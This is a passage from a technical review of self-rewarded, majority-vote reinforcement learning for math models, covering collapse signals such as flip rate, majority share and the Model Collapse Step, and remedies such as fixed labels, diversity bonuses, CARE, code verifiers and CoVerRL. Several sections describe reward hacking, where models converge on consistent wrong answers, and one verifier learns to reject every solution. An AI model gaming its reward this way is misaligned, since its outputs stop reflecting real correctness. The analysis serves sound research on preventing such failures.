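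In their account, flips are common early in training, while the leading answers are close, and become rare as the votes settle. Pass@1 visibly drops only after flips become rare. The period of frequent flips lasted about the first third of training on MATH-500 and was shorter on AIME. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of responses while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it fell.

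Those two percentages seem to cover only problems that ended up degraded or always wrong, since Lin and colleagues take them from their analysis of that group. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about the flip rate, because correct answers are bound to be rare at the end among problems chosen because they ended badly. On problems that ended well, the flip rate would also have fallen, as it does on C, while correct answers became more common.

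Problem A from earlier sections shows the same thing. Two votes of eight rollouts each would disagree about 47% of the time at the start and almost never after three full updates. Swapping the probabilities of the right and wrong answers wouldn't change either figure.

It isn't even clear whether frequent or rare flips should cause alarm. One part of Lin and colleagues' remedy multiplies the reward by 1 − 0.5 × FR, among other factors. This weakens updates while labels are flipping, when the correct answer was still common by their figures, and restores them once the flips stop. Their abstract describes the opposite, with weaker updates as the flip rate declines. (Another part of the remedy does skip some updates after a contested vote has settled.)

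A wrong answer that wins every vote from the start never produces a flip. Even among degraded problems, roughly 70% across the three models already had a wrong answer with at least half of the responses in the early phase.

Lin and colleagues try to cover this gap with a second rule, which cuts the reward by 15% when a problem's flip rate has never exceeded 0.3 and its majority share has averaged more than 0.6 over the last five votes. They reason that the model is probably stuck on a wrong answer. But a model also keeps giving the same answer on problems it has always solved. Qwen3-4B was consistently right on 74.4% of MATH-500 problems, so most of the problems flagged there would presumably have correct labels. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat a lack of competition between answers as a sign of harmless convergence.

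The flip rate also requires repeated votes on the same problem. Lin and colleagues made 30 or 60 passes through small benchmarks, but a single pass through DAPO's 17,398 problems gives each problem only one vote, so the flip rate can't be computed. Shafayat and colleagues' run on that set began to decline during the first pass, before any problem had a second vote. Someone monitoring such a run could regularly draw fresh rollouts for a fixed sample of problems and compare the votes without labels.

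The alarm threshold is harder to choose without labels. Lin and colleagues compared thresholds from 0.10 to 0.50 by accuracy on one model and benchmark. They warn that settings tuned on one dataset may do worse on another. They also say the method works best when initial pass@1 is between about 30% and 70%, which a user can't check without correct answers.

### Majority share

Accuracy can't exceed the majority share, so an average share of 0.4 means that at most 40% of the rollouts are correct. A high share doesn't guarantee that the majority answer is correct, so Wang and colleagues treat the share only as a measure of stability. If 31 of 32 rollouts agree, a new sample will almost certainly give the same label, whereas a label that won with 12 of 32 may change. Their method makes more cautious updates when the share is low.

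How fast the majority share rises might be more informative than how high it is. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 questions twice, once with majority votes and once with correct answers. With voting, the majority share rose much faster and soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy leveled off at around step 125. Accuracy started at 7.5% and ended at 22.1% with voting and 62.7% with correct answers. They conclude that voting favors consistent wrong answers over correct ones.

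The 62.7% probably overstates the harm from voting, because the model trained on the answer key may have memorized some answers to its 30 training questions, which were also the test questions. A simpler explanation for the leveling off is that GRPO gives no training signal when all rollouts for a question agree.

A fast rise in the majority share is hard to recognize without the second run, which needs an answer key. The final level doesn't help much either, because a model that is right 62.7% of the time must have a majority share at least that high on the same rollouts. The accuracy lost by training with voting instead of the key also varied widely between models. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the same benchmark ended at 33.0% with voting and 34.1% with the key, but Yang and colleagues show the majority share only for Qwen2.5-7B.

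### Why medium agreement is the noisiest

Majority share can still help sort problems by how doubtful their labels are. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026) sampled 64 responses to each prompt and grouped the answers by how often they appeared. Common answers were mostly right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those of medium frequency were the least predictable.

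This is what overlap between right and wrong answers would produce. Right answers tend to appear often and wrong ones seldom, but some hard problems have a fairly rare right answer, and some tempting mistakes are fairly common. Both end up in the middle. The following counts are invented:

| Appearances in 64 responses | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
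| 1–5 | 10 | 490 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 20–30 | 40 | 40 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 55–64 | 190 | 10 | 95% | 0.05 |

If a share q of the answers in a group is correct, the variance of correctness is q(1 − q), which peaks at q = 1/2. When q is one half, how often an answer appeared predicts whether it is correct no better than a coin toss.

GRPO makes this worse. With a majority share of s, the average absolute advantage is 2√(s(1 − s)), which is 0.66 when one of eight rollouts gets the reward, 1 when four do and 0.66 when seven do. The total push is therefore strongest when half the rollouts agree. The researchers emphasize that GRPO gives extra weight to rare rewards. When they removed the normalization, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.6% instead of 15.8% on AIME 2024 after TTRL, and 75.0% instead of 73.0% on MATH-500.

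Less noisy labels can be more harmful if their errors are harder to correct. A later vote may still overturn a wrong answer that won with 25 of 64 responses, but it will hardly ever overturn one that won with 60.

Training also changes the relationship between an answer's frequency and its correctness. In problem A, three updates raise the wrong answer's share of responses from 45%, which looks doubtful, to 94%, which looks safe. The majority answer's share before training is therefore a better guide to which labels to suspect. The cutoffs still have to be set using labelled problems similar to the training set, because the same share can mean different things on different problems. On MATH-500, a very common answer is usually right, but in Wang and colleagues' AIME 2025 run, nearly unanimous answers were almost always wrong.

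### Distance from the starting model

Researchers can also measure how much training has changed a model, which requires no correct answers. They sample responses from the current model, compute each response's log-probability under the current and starting models, and average the difference. This average estimates the KL divergence between the two models.

In Shafayat and colleagues' long run on the DAPO problems, the divergence jumped when accuracy collapsed, so a sudden jump is a good reason to stop a run and inspect its outputs. But because the jump came at the same time as the collapse, the researchers could have learned from it that they needed to go back to an earlier checkpoint, but not which one.

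Slow growth in a model's distance from its starting point is harder to interpret, because successful training also increases that distance. He and colleagues compared training set sizes and found that a run that showed reward hacking ended only about twice as far from the starting model as one that didn't. That is a narrow margin for setting a threshold, and they didn't test a threshold on other models.

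Averaging divergence over tokens can also hide a false consensus. When a wrong answer goes from half of the rollouts to all of them, the divergence is 0.69, which is only 0.0014 per token in a 500-token response. The change would be easier to see in the answer tokens alone, which Ye and colleagues tracked separately.

Yang and colleagues tracked a related quantity, the model's confidence in its responses, while training Qwen3-8B on AMC. Confidence rose quickly, then more slowly, and leveled off at about step 100. The plateau shows when the model settled, but confidence would level off the same way if the model had settled on wrong answers.

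### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which a model's reward accuracy falls below 1% under a majority-vote reward. They propose it as a low-compute way to choose a starting model for ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key, because models that collapsed later tended to gain more from that training.

Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, the collapse step predicted gains from training with correct labels better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did. The gain was the rise in a model's AIME 2024 score after one pass through DAPO.

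To make the test cheaper, He and colleagues used single-problem updates, which hasten collapse. The seven models then collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps, or 662 steps in total. Their cost estimate assumes 7,000 tokens per response and eight rollouts per problem:

| Method | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full training with a key | 7,000 × 8 × 17,000 problems × 7 models | 6.66 billion |
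| Model Collapse Step | 7,000 × 8 × 32 problems × 662 steps | 1.19 billion |

The reported 5.6-fold saving assumes 32 problems per step, though the paper's default is 64. If the short runs used the default, the saving would be only 2.8-fold.

The seven results also form two clusters, one at 14 to 22 steps and the other at 112 to 195, which makes them less informative than they look. If the clusters match model families, the association may mostly reflect a difference between families. Testing more models within one family would help show whether it does.

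He et al. recommend the method even when nobody can verify the model's answers, but reward accuracy can't be calculated without an answer key. Their claim to need no correct answers is true only of the training, which uses votes alone. Detecting the collapse, which is the test's only result, requires the key.

The need for labels matters little for the method's intended use, because anyone who plans to train with an answer key will have them. A few hundred may be enough. If no rollout for 300 randomly chosen problems gets the right reward, reward accuracy is probably below 1%. The need for labels matters more for someone who has none and wants to know whether a self-rewarded run has collapsed.

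He and colleagues don't report testing a label-free substitute. An obvious candidate, the step at which the majority-vote reward reaches its maximum, would have wrongly signaled a collapse in their run on 32 random problems. The reward approached its maximum in that run, but most responses stayed correct. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reward reached its maximum by about step 180, and reward accuracy was near zero by step 200.

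A low majority share can at least rule out a collapse in their sense. Reward accuracy can fall below 1% only if nearly every vote is wrong and nearly every rollout gives either the winning answer or the correct one. The winning answer is at least as common as the correct one, so the majority share must average at least about one half. A run with a lower average may still be failing in another way, such as producing a different wrong answer in every rollout.

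### Leading a collapse and predicting one

A signal leads a collapse if it changes beforehand in runs already known to have collapsed. To show that the signal predicts collapse, researchers would have to set a rule in advance, apply it to new runs, and count both missed collapses and false alarms. For example, 3 of 30 TTRL runs collapsed in Wang and colleagues' experiments. If the flip rate had fallen in all 30, as it may well do whenever answers converge, an alarm based on that fall would have caught all 3 collapses but also raised 27 false alarms.

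Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with plain TTRL and with several versions of their remedy. The flip rates differed sharply early on, and the full remedy's accuracy advantage appeared after those rates had settled. The researchers describe this timing as causal evidence. On AMC, the full remedy ended at 53.8% accuracy, compared with 52.4% for plain TTRL.

That is a difference of about one problem out of 83. The paper describes final accuracy as nearly the same for every version, which suggests that large differences in the flip rate had little effect on it. The remedy also rescaled rewards and skipped updates, which could have improved accuracy regardless of the flip rate.

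The Model Collapse Step has better support as a predictor, because He and colleagues compared it with a separately measured outcome. But that outcome was the gain from training with an answer key, not the collapse of a later self-rewarded run. They suggest that short diagnostic runs could help decide when to stop training, but they don't report trying this. The number of steps wouldn't carry over directly, because the short runs use settings chosen to speed up collapse. When they changed those settings, only the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable.

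Testing an alarm properly would require many runs with different models, datasets and random seeds, including runs that stay healthy. Researchers could set the threshold on some of the runs and test it on the rest, using correct answers only afterward to check which runs had collapsed. Even an alarm that caught 30 out of 30 new collapses could miss up to about 10% of future ones. Deliberately speeding up collapse would make it practical to produce 30 collapses with small models, but an alarm that works when collapse happens within 20 steps might not work when it takes 1,000.

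## What do attempted remedies reveal about the cause?

Every remedy for self-rewarded training also tests a suspected cause of its failure. If training fails because the labels change along with the model, keeping them fixed should help. If it fails because correct answers vanish from the samples, rewarding variety should help. If it fails because the labels are wrong, information from outside the vote should help. A higher pass@1 can't show which cause is responsible, because sharpening alone can raise it. Changes in the labels, in pass@k and in results on individual problems are more informative.

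### Keeping the labels fixed

Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training it, stored the winning answers, and then trained the model against them. Held-out accuracy was about as high as with fresh votes and much more stable. In their setting, taking a new vote at every step therefore added little accuracy and contributed to the instability.

Many of the stored labels were wrong, and training never corrected them. But the model could no longer change the labels by changing its own answers. If it answered 1 to every question, for example, it would earn a reward only on problems whose stored answer happened to be 1, which are a small share of any varied set.

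Fixed labels don't help when the first vote on a problem was wrong. On problem A from earlier sections, the stored label would be the wrong answer, and every update would reinforce it without even a small chance that a later vote would overturn it. Fixed labels also don't guarantee stability. In the run by He and colleagues that made 1,024 updates on old rollouts, the labels were fixed too, and benchmark accuracy fell to zero.

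Early stopping doesn't remove any cause of the decline, but it suggests how broad the decline is. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems (about 174), along with their correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so the model seems to have lost a general ability at that point rather than its answers to a few kinds of problem. Stopping there can't restore correct answers that the model lost earlier in the run.

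They also trained on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, chosen either by the untrained model's success rate, which requires an answer key, or by the share of its answers that matched the most common one, which doesn't. Both versions were about as accurate as ordinary training with an answer key on the full set, and neither showed reward hacking in three passes. The paper describes the hacking as delayed in the text but as prevented in a caption. Three passes take about 1,090 steps at the default batch size, well past the 400 to 600 steps at which accuracy peaked on the full set. This supports the claim that hacking was delayed, but not that it was prevented.

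Compared with the full set, the easy third has votes that are more often right, rollouts that agree sooner (which ends the updates), and fewer problems. Size alone probably isn't the explanation, since He and colleagues saw hacking on sets as small as 512 problems, though with a different model.

### Rewarding rare answers

Hwang and Hwang tested whether a bonus for rare answers preserves alternative answers. Each rollout gets an extra reward of −c log q, where q is the share of rollouts that give the same answer and c sets the strength of the bonus.

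The strength it needs follows from a group that has almost collapsed, with G − 1 rollouts giving the leading answer and one giving another. The vote pays the leader 1 and the other answer 0. The bonus pays the leader c log(G/(G − 1)) and the other answer c log G. The rare answer comes out ahead if

$$c\log(G-1) > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad c > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

With eight rollouts, the threshold is about 0.51.

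This holds if the bonus joins the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Near collapse that standard deviation is small, so the division magnifies the vote's reward, about threefold for eight rollouts. A bonus added afterward misses out on this and has to be larger. Hwang and Hwang calculated these thresholds for problems with free-form answers:

| Rollouts per group | Bonus added before the division | Added after, to keep a varied model varied | Added after, to undo a collapse |
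|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.514 | 1.375 | 1.554 |
| 16 | 0.369 | 0.938 | 1.526 |
| 32 | 0.291 | 0.705 | 1.674 |
| 64 | 0.241 | 0.565 | 1.946 |

Preventing a collapse takes two to three times as strong a bonus after the division as before it. Undoing one takes three to eight times as strong a bonus. In the same analysis, raising the sampling temperature changes how fast a model collapses but not whether it does.

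They tested the prediction with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the untrained model's most frequent answer was wrong on half of them. A bonus of 0.6 lies above the threshold for one placement and below it for the other. After 200 steps, between 62% and 79% of the eligible problems had collapsed onto one answer without a bonus or with the bonus added after the division. With the bonus added before it, at most 1.9% had. (A few problems didn't count because one answer dominated them from the start, or because too few responses contained an answer at all.)

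| | Untrained | Voting | Voting with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 (%) | 35.4 | 48.1 | 36.5 |
| Pass@32 (%) | – | 56.1 | 71.0 |
| Correct after a reward model picks one of 32 (%) | 60.3 | 52.6 | 56.9 |

The bonus kept many more correct answers among the samples, but it eliminated nearly all the gain in pass@1. As in the earlier two-problem benchmark, sharpening alone would bring pass@1 toward 50%, because the first vote is right on half of the problems. Plain voting reached 48.1%. So on these problems, the same sharpening largely explains both the gain in accuracy and the loss of alternative answers.

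The last row reports a test of whether the surviving answers are useful, in which a separate model that scores solutions chose the best of 32 responses. It did better with responses from the model trained with the bonus than from the one trained without it, but better still with the untrained model's responses. The bonus therefore limited the damage but added nothing that this test could detect.

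### Why variety can't correct a wrong majority

The bonus and the vote both depend only on how common an answer is, so neither treats the correct answer differently from an equally common wrong one. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in a simplified model of one problem, any such rule preserves the order of the answers' probabilities.

On problem A, the wrong answer starts out more probable than the correct one. Under small, smooth updates, the correct answer could overtake it only after the two became equally probable. But a rule that treats all answers alike would then change both probabilities by the same amount, so they would stay equal. A strong bonus can narrow the gap from 0.45 against 0.35 to about 0.21 against 0.20, but it can't reverse the order.

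Real training doesn't meet these conditions exactly, because some votes are lucky and updates on one problem affect others. In a multiple-choice experiment by Hwang and Hwang, the dominant letter on some questions changed even after the answers had collapsed, but the changes were unrelated to which letter was correct. Reliably correcting a wrong majority requires a signal that distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

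### Removing or correcting wrong labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested the effect of wrong labels directly. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the DAPO problems, with eight rollouts each. When the labels came from ordinary votes, accuracy rose and then dropped sharply, and label accuracy had been falling steadily before the drop. In a second set of runs, they used the answer key to skip every problem whose vote was wrong, and accuracy stayed stable.

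They then asked which wrong labels are worth paying someone to correct. Correcting a limited number of wrong labels at random didn't stop the collapse. Nor did choosing the problems with the most scattered answers or the least probable responses. What largely worked was choosing the labels whose correction would change the update most. They measure this change as the distance between the advantages that the key and the vote would give the same rollouts:

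$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left(A_i^{\text{key}} - A_i^{\text{vote}}\right)^2}$$

For the coat problem, where 100 is correct and 96 is the tempting mistake, the formula gives these values:

| Eight rollouts | Gap |
|---|---|
| Seven 96, one 100 | 5.66 |
| Five 96, two 100, one 64 | 5.28 |
| Two 96, six other wrong answers, all different | 2.83 |
| Eight 96 | 0 |

The gap is largest when the majority answer is wrong and all the others are correct, because every advantage then has the wrong sign. The gap is smaller when the wrong answers are scattered, which may be why choosing questions by how scattered their answers were worked poorly. It is zero when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, since neither the vote nor the answer key would produce an update. A purchased label therefore helps most while the model still sometimes produces the correct answer. Wrong labels and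 lost alternatives are hard to separate as causes because even a correct label can't bring the alternatives back once they are gone.

Calculating the gap requires the correct answer, so it can't be used to choose which problems to label. CARE, the method Wang, Lu and colleagues propose, uses two small classifiers to predict which votes are reliable and how large the gap is for the rest. It requests labels for 20% of the problems in each batch, keeps the vote on the 10% or 25% that look most reliable, and drops everything else. Over two passes through DAPO, that comes to roughly 7,000 label requests, which is small only in comparison with labeling every problem.

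| Training labels | 1.7B (%) | 4B (%) | 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Votes, plus 20% correct labels chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Votes, plus 20% chosen by the true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Full answer key | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

(Scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.)

CARE beats selection by the true gap, which is odd because its classifiers can only estimate that gap. This is probably because CARE also discards more than half of each batch, while the other mixed runs keep training on doubtful votes. The comparison methods improved when Wang, Lu and colleagues trained them only on their purchased labels. These experiments are therefore strong evidence that wrong votes do harm, but CARE's lead over voting combines the benefit of the labels it buys with the benefit of discarding votes.

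### Checking answers with code

Liao and colleagues had a second model turn each rollout's calculation into a short program. If the program's output matched the rollout's answer, that rollout counted as five votes instead of one. Suppose the coat vote is five for 96, two for 100 and one for 64. If only the two correct rollouts pass, 100 wins by ten votes to five. If two of the rollouts that answered 96 also pass, 96 wins by thirteen to ten.

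Wrong answers can easily pass a check that runs code, because a program that repeats the mistaken calculation, 80 × 1.2, also gets 96. Running code catches arithmetic errors, but it catches a misunderstood question only if the program sets the problem up differently.

The check was only modestly accurate. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its verdicts were right 73.3% of the time, 39.4% of the rollouts that passed were correct, and 59.1% of the correct rollouts passed. These figures imply that only about 20% of all the checked rollouts were correct, so rejecting everything would have been right about 80% of the time. Still, a rollout that passed was about twice as likely to be correct as the average rollout, which makes the check useful as a weight. Results were less reliable when Liao and colleagues counted only the rollouts that passed.

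With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the method raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 15.8% under TTRL to 20.8%. The same verifier without code execution reached 18.3%, so running the code accounted for about half of the gain. The verifier was a separate model specialized in programming. When the trained model wrote its own checks, accuracy was only 16.7%, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from checking and how much from the verifier's skill at writing code. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B kept nearly all of their gains when they wrote their own checks.

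The improvement also carried over to other problems. When models were trained on one of three benchmarks and tested on all three, accuracy was higher than with TTRL in all nine combinations, by 3.0 points on average.

The clearest result came from logic puzzles about two people who each either always lie or always tell the truth. The verifier translated each puzzle into formulas, and a logic solver checked the answer. Accuracy was 52.1% before training, 48.6% after TTRL and 78.5% with the solver. This is good evidence that reliable outside information corrects errors that voting can't. But each puzzle has only four possible answers, so a correct translation comes close to supplying the right one.

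### Asking the question another way

Rewording a question takes less computation than running a solver. Co-rewarding, tested by Ye and colleagues as CoReward, uses answers to one wording to reward responses to another. Self-Harmony has the model reword the question and scores each answer by the harmonic mean of its shares of the responses to the two wordings. If a wrong answer has 60% of the responses to the original but 10% to the reworded version, it scores 0.17. A correct answer with 30% for each version scores 0.30 and becomes the label.

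Comparing answers across rewordings of a problem helps with mistakes that depend on wording. Such mistakes exist. Shao and colleagues found that putting the same problem in a new story changed how Qwen2.5-Math-7B tried to solve it. But a mistake that comes from a misunderstanding survives rewording. A model that tries to undo a 20% discount by adding 20% to the discounted price will probably do so whether the question is about a coat or a bicycle. In Ye and colleagues' runs, Co-rewarding still degraded over ten passes, which suggests that answers can agree across wordings and still be wrong, as they can within a single wording.

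### Training a verifier on the votes

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained one model both to solve problems and to verify solutions. After each vote, the model checks up to eight solutions that reached the winning answer, and the problem stays in training only if most of the verdicts are favorable. Verification training rewards the model for approving the winning answer and rejecting the rarest one.

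This process uses no reference answers, but if most majority answers in the training set are right, the verifier can still learn what sound solutions tend to look like. It can then apply what it learned to a problem where the majority is wrong.

When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on MATH with TTRL, reward accuracy fell from about 95% to 80%, while label accuracy stayed near 70%. With the verifier, reward accuracy stayed above 90% and label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%.

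Part of that rise comes from dropping problems. By the end, the verifier was rejecting nearly half of the wrong answers and about 5% of the right ones. If those rates apply to whole problems, filtering would raise a label accuracy of 70% to about 82% even if the votes did not improve. To reach 88%, the votes would have to be right about 79% of the time before filtering. By this rough estimate, better voting and dropping problems each account for half of the 18-point improvement.

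Dropping problems by majority share worked less well. Pan and colleagues tried discarding problems with a share below 0.1 or 0.2. Label accuracy was higher at first but drifted back to TTRL's level, because training raised the share on wrong answers too. Shafayat and colleagues also relied on majority share for their curriculum, but they measured it once, before training could inflate it.

Removing parts of the method shows that cleaner labels aren't the whole story. These are first-attempt accuracies, averaged over four benchmarks:

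| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| TTRL | 33.1 |
| Filtering with an untrained verifier | 33.4 |
| Trained verifier, no filtering | 34.6 |
| Full method | 36.9 |

Learning to verify added about 1.5 points even when the verdicts didn't affect which problems stayed in training, so practice at judging solutions may itself make the model better at writing them.

The full method also let an update raise a token's probability by up to 28%, compared with 20% in TTRL, which could help preserve variety. Judging by the second row, this higher limit is unlikely to explain the whole gain, assuming that version also used it.

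Training a verifier can introduce a different problem. When Pan and colleagues combined majority votes with an existing method for training verifiers, the Llama model learned to reject every solution, right or wrong, and its accuracy after revision dropped from about 45% to nearly zero. Their own method avoids this in part by using equal numbers of examples to approve and to reject.

### Fewer degraded problems or a higher score

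TTRL-Guard, the remedy by Lin and colleagues, uses no outside information. It combines the reward scaling and skipped updates described earlier with small rewards for common minority answers. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the share of problems on which the model got worse, counting both of the paper's categories of decline, was 60.2% under TTRL and 28.0% under TTRL-Guard. The share on which it stayed reliably right rose from 2.8% to 32.0%, but the share it always got wrong fell only from 36.4% to 35.2%. If these figures are right, the method preserved correct answers the model could already give and taught it very little.

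The earlier doubts about these categories also apply to TTRL-Guard. By the same arithmetic, its category data allow a final accuracy of at most about 49%, but its reported pass@1 is 57.3%. The direction of the change may still be right.

SCOPE, a rival method that weights votes by the model's confidence in each step, scored 61.7% with the same model and benchmark. Lin and colleagues attribute its lead over TTRL-Guard entirely to sharpening on problems the model could already solve. SCOPE has the higher pass@1, but TTRL-Guard protects more problems.

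It is difficult to tell which part of TTRL-Guard provides the protection. Multiplying every reward in a group by the same weight has no effect under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. The weighting can work only if it applies to the update itself, as it does in the method's combined formula. TTRL-Guard also skips up to a quarter of the problems at each step, and training less would by itself preserve more of the model's original answers.

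### Which causes the evidence separates

Fixed labels kept training stable even though many were wrong, while masking kept it stable by removing the wrong ones. These results seem to point to different causes, but they are consistent if the general collapse comes from labels that *become* wrong during training. Fixing the labels prevents new errors, and masking keeps the model from learning them. The wrong-label runs by Shao and colleagues also fit this explanation, since those labels never changed and MATH-500 scores still rose. However, the experiments used different models and update rules, and masking also reduced the amount of training.

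False consensus on a single problem has a different cause. Fixed labels do not remove it, and a bonus for rare answers keeps the correct answer available without making it the majority answer. Only information that distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones can reliably fix it, and that information is most useful before the correct answer disappears from the rollouts.

None of the comparisons above fully separates the benefit of better labels from the benefit of dropping doubtful problems, because the easy curriculum, CARE, the trained verifier and TTRL-Guard all skip or remove some problems. A cleaner test would train four copies of one model, one for each combination of fixed or fresh votes and masked or unmasked wrong labels. A fifth copy would drop problems at random at the same rate as masking does, and all five would make the same number of updates. Pass@k and the outcome for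 each problem would then show whether a remedy corrected wrong majorities, preserved right ones or only slowed training.
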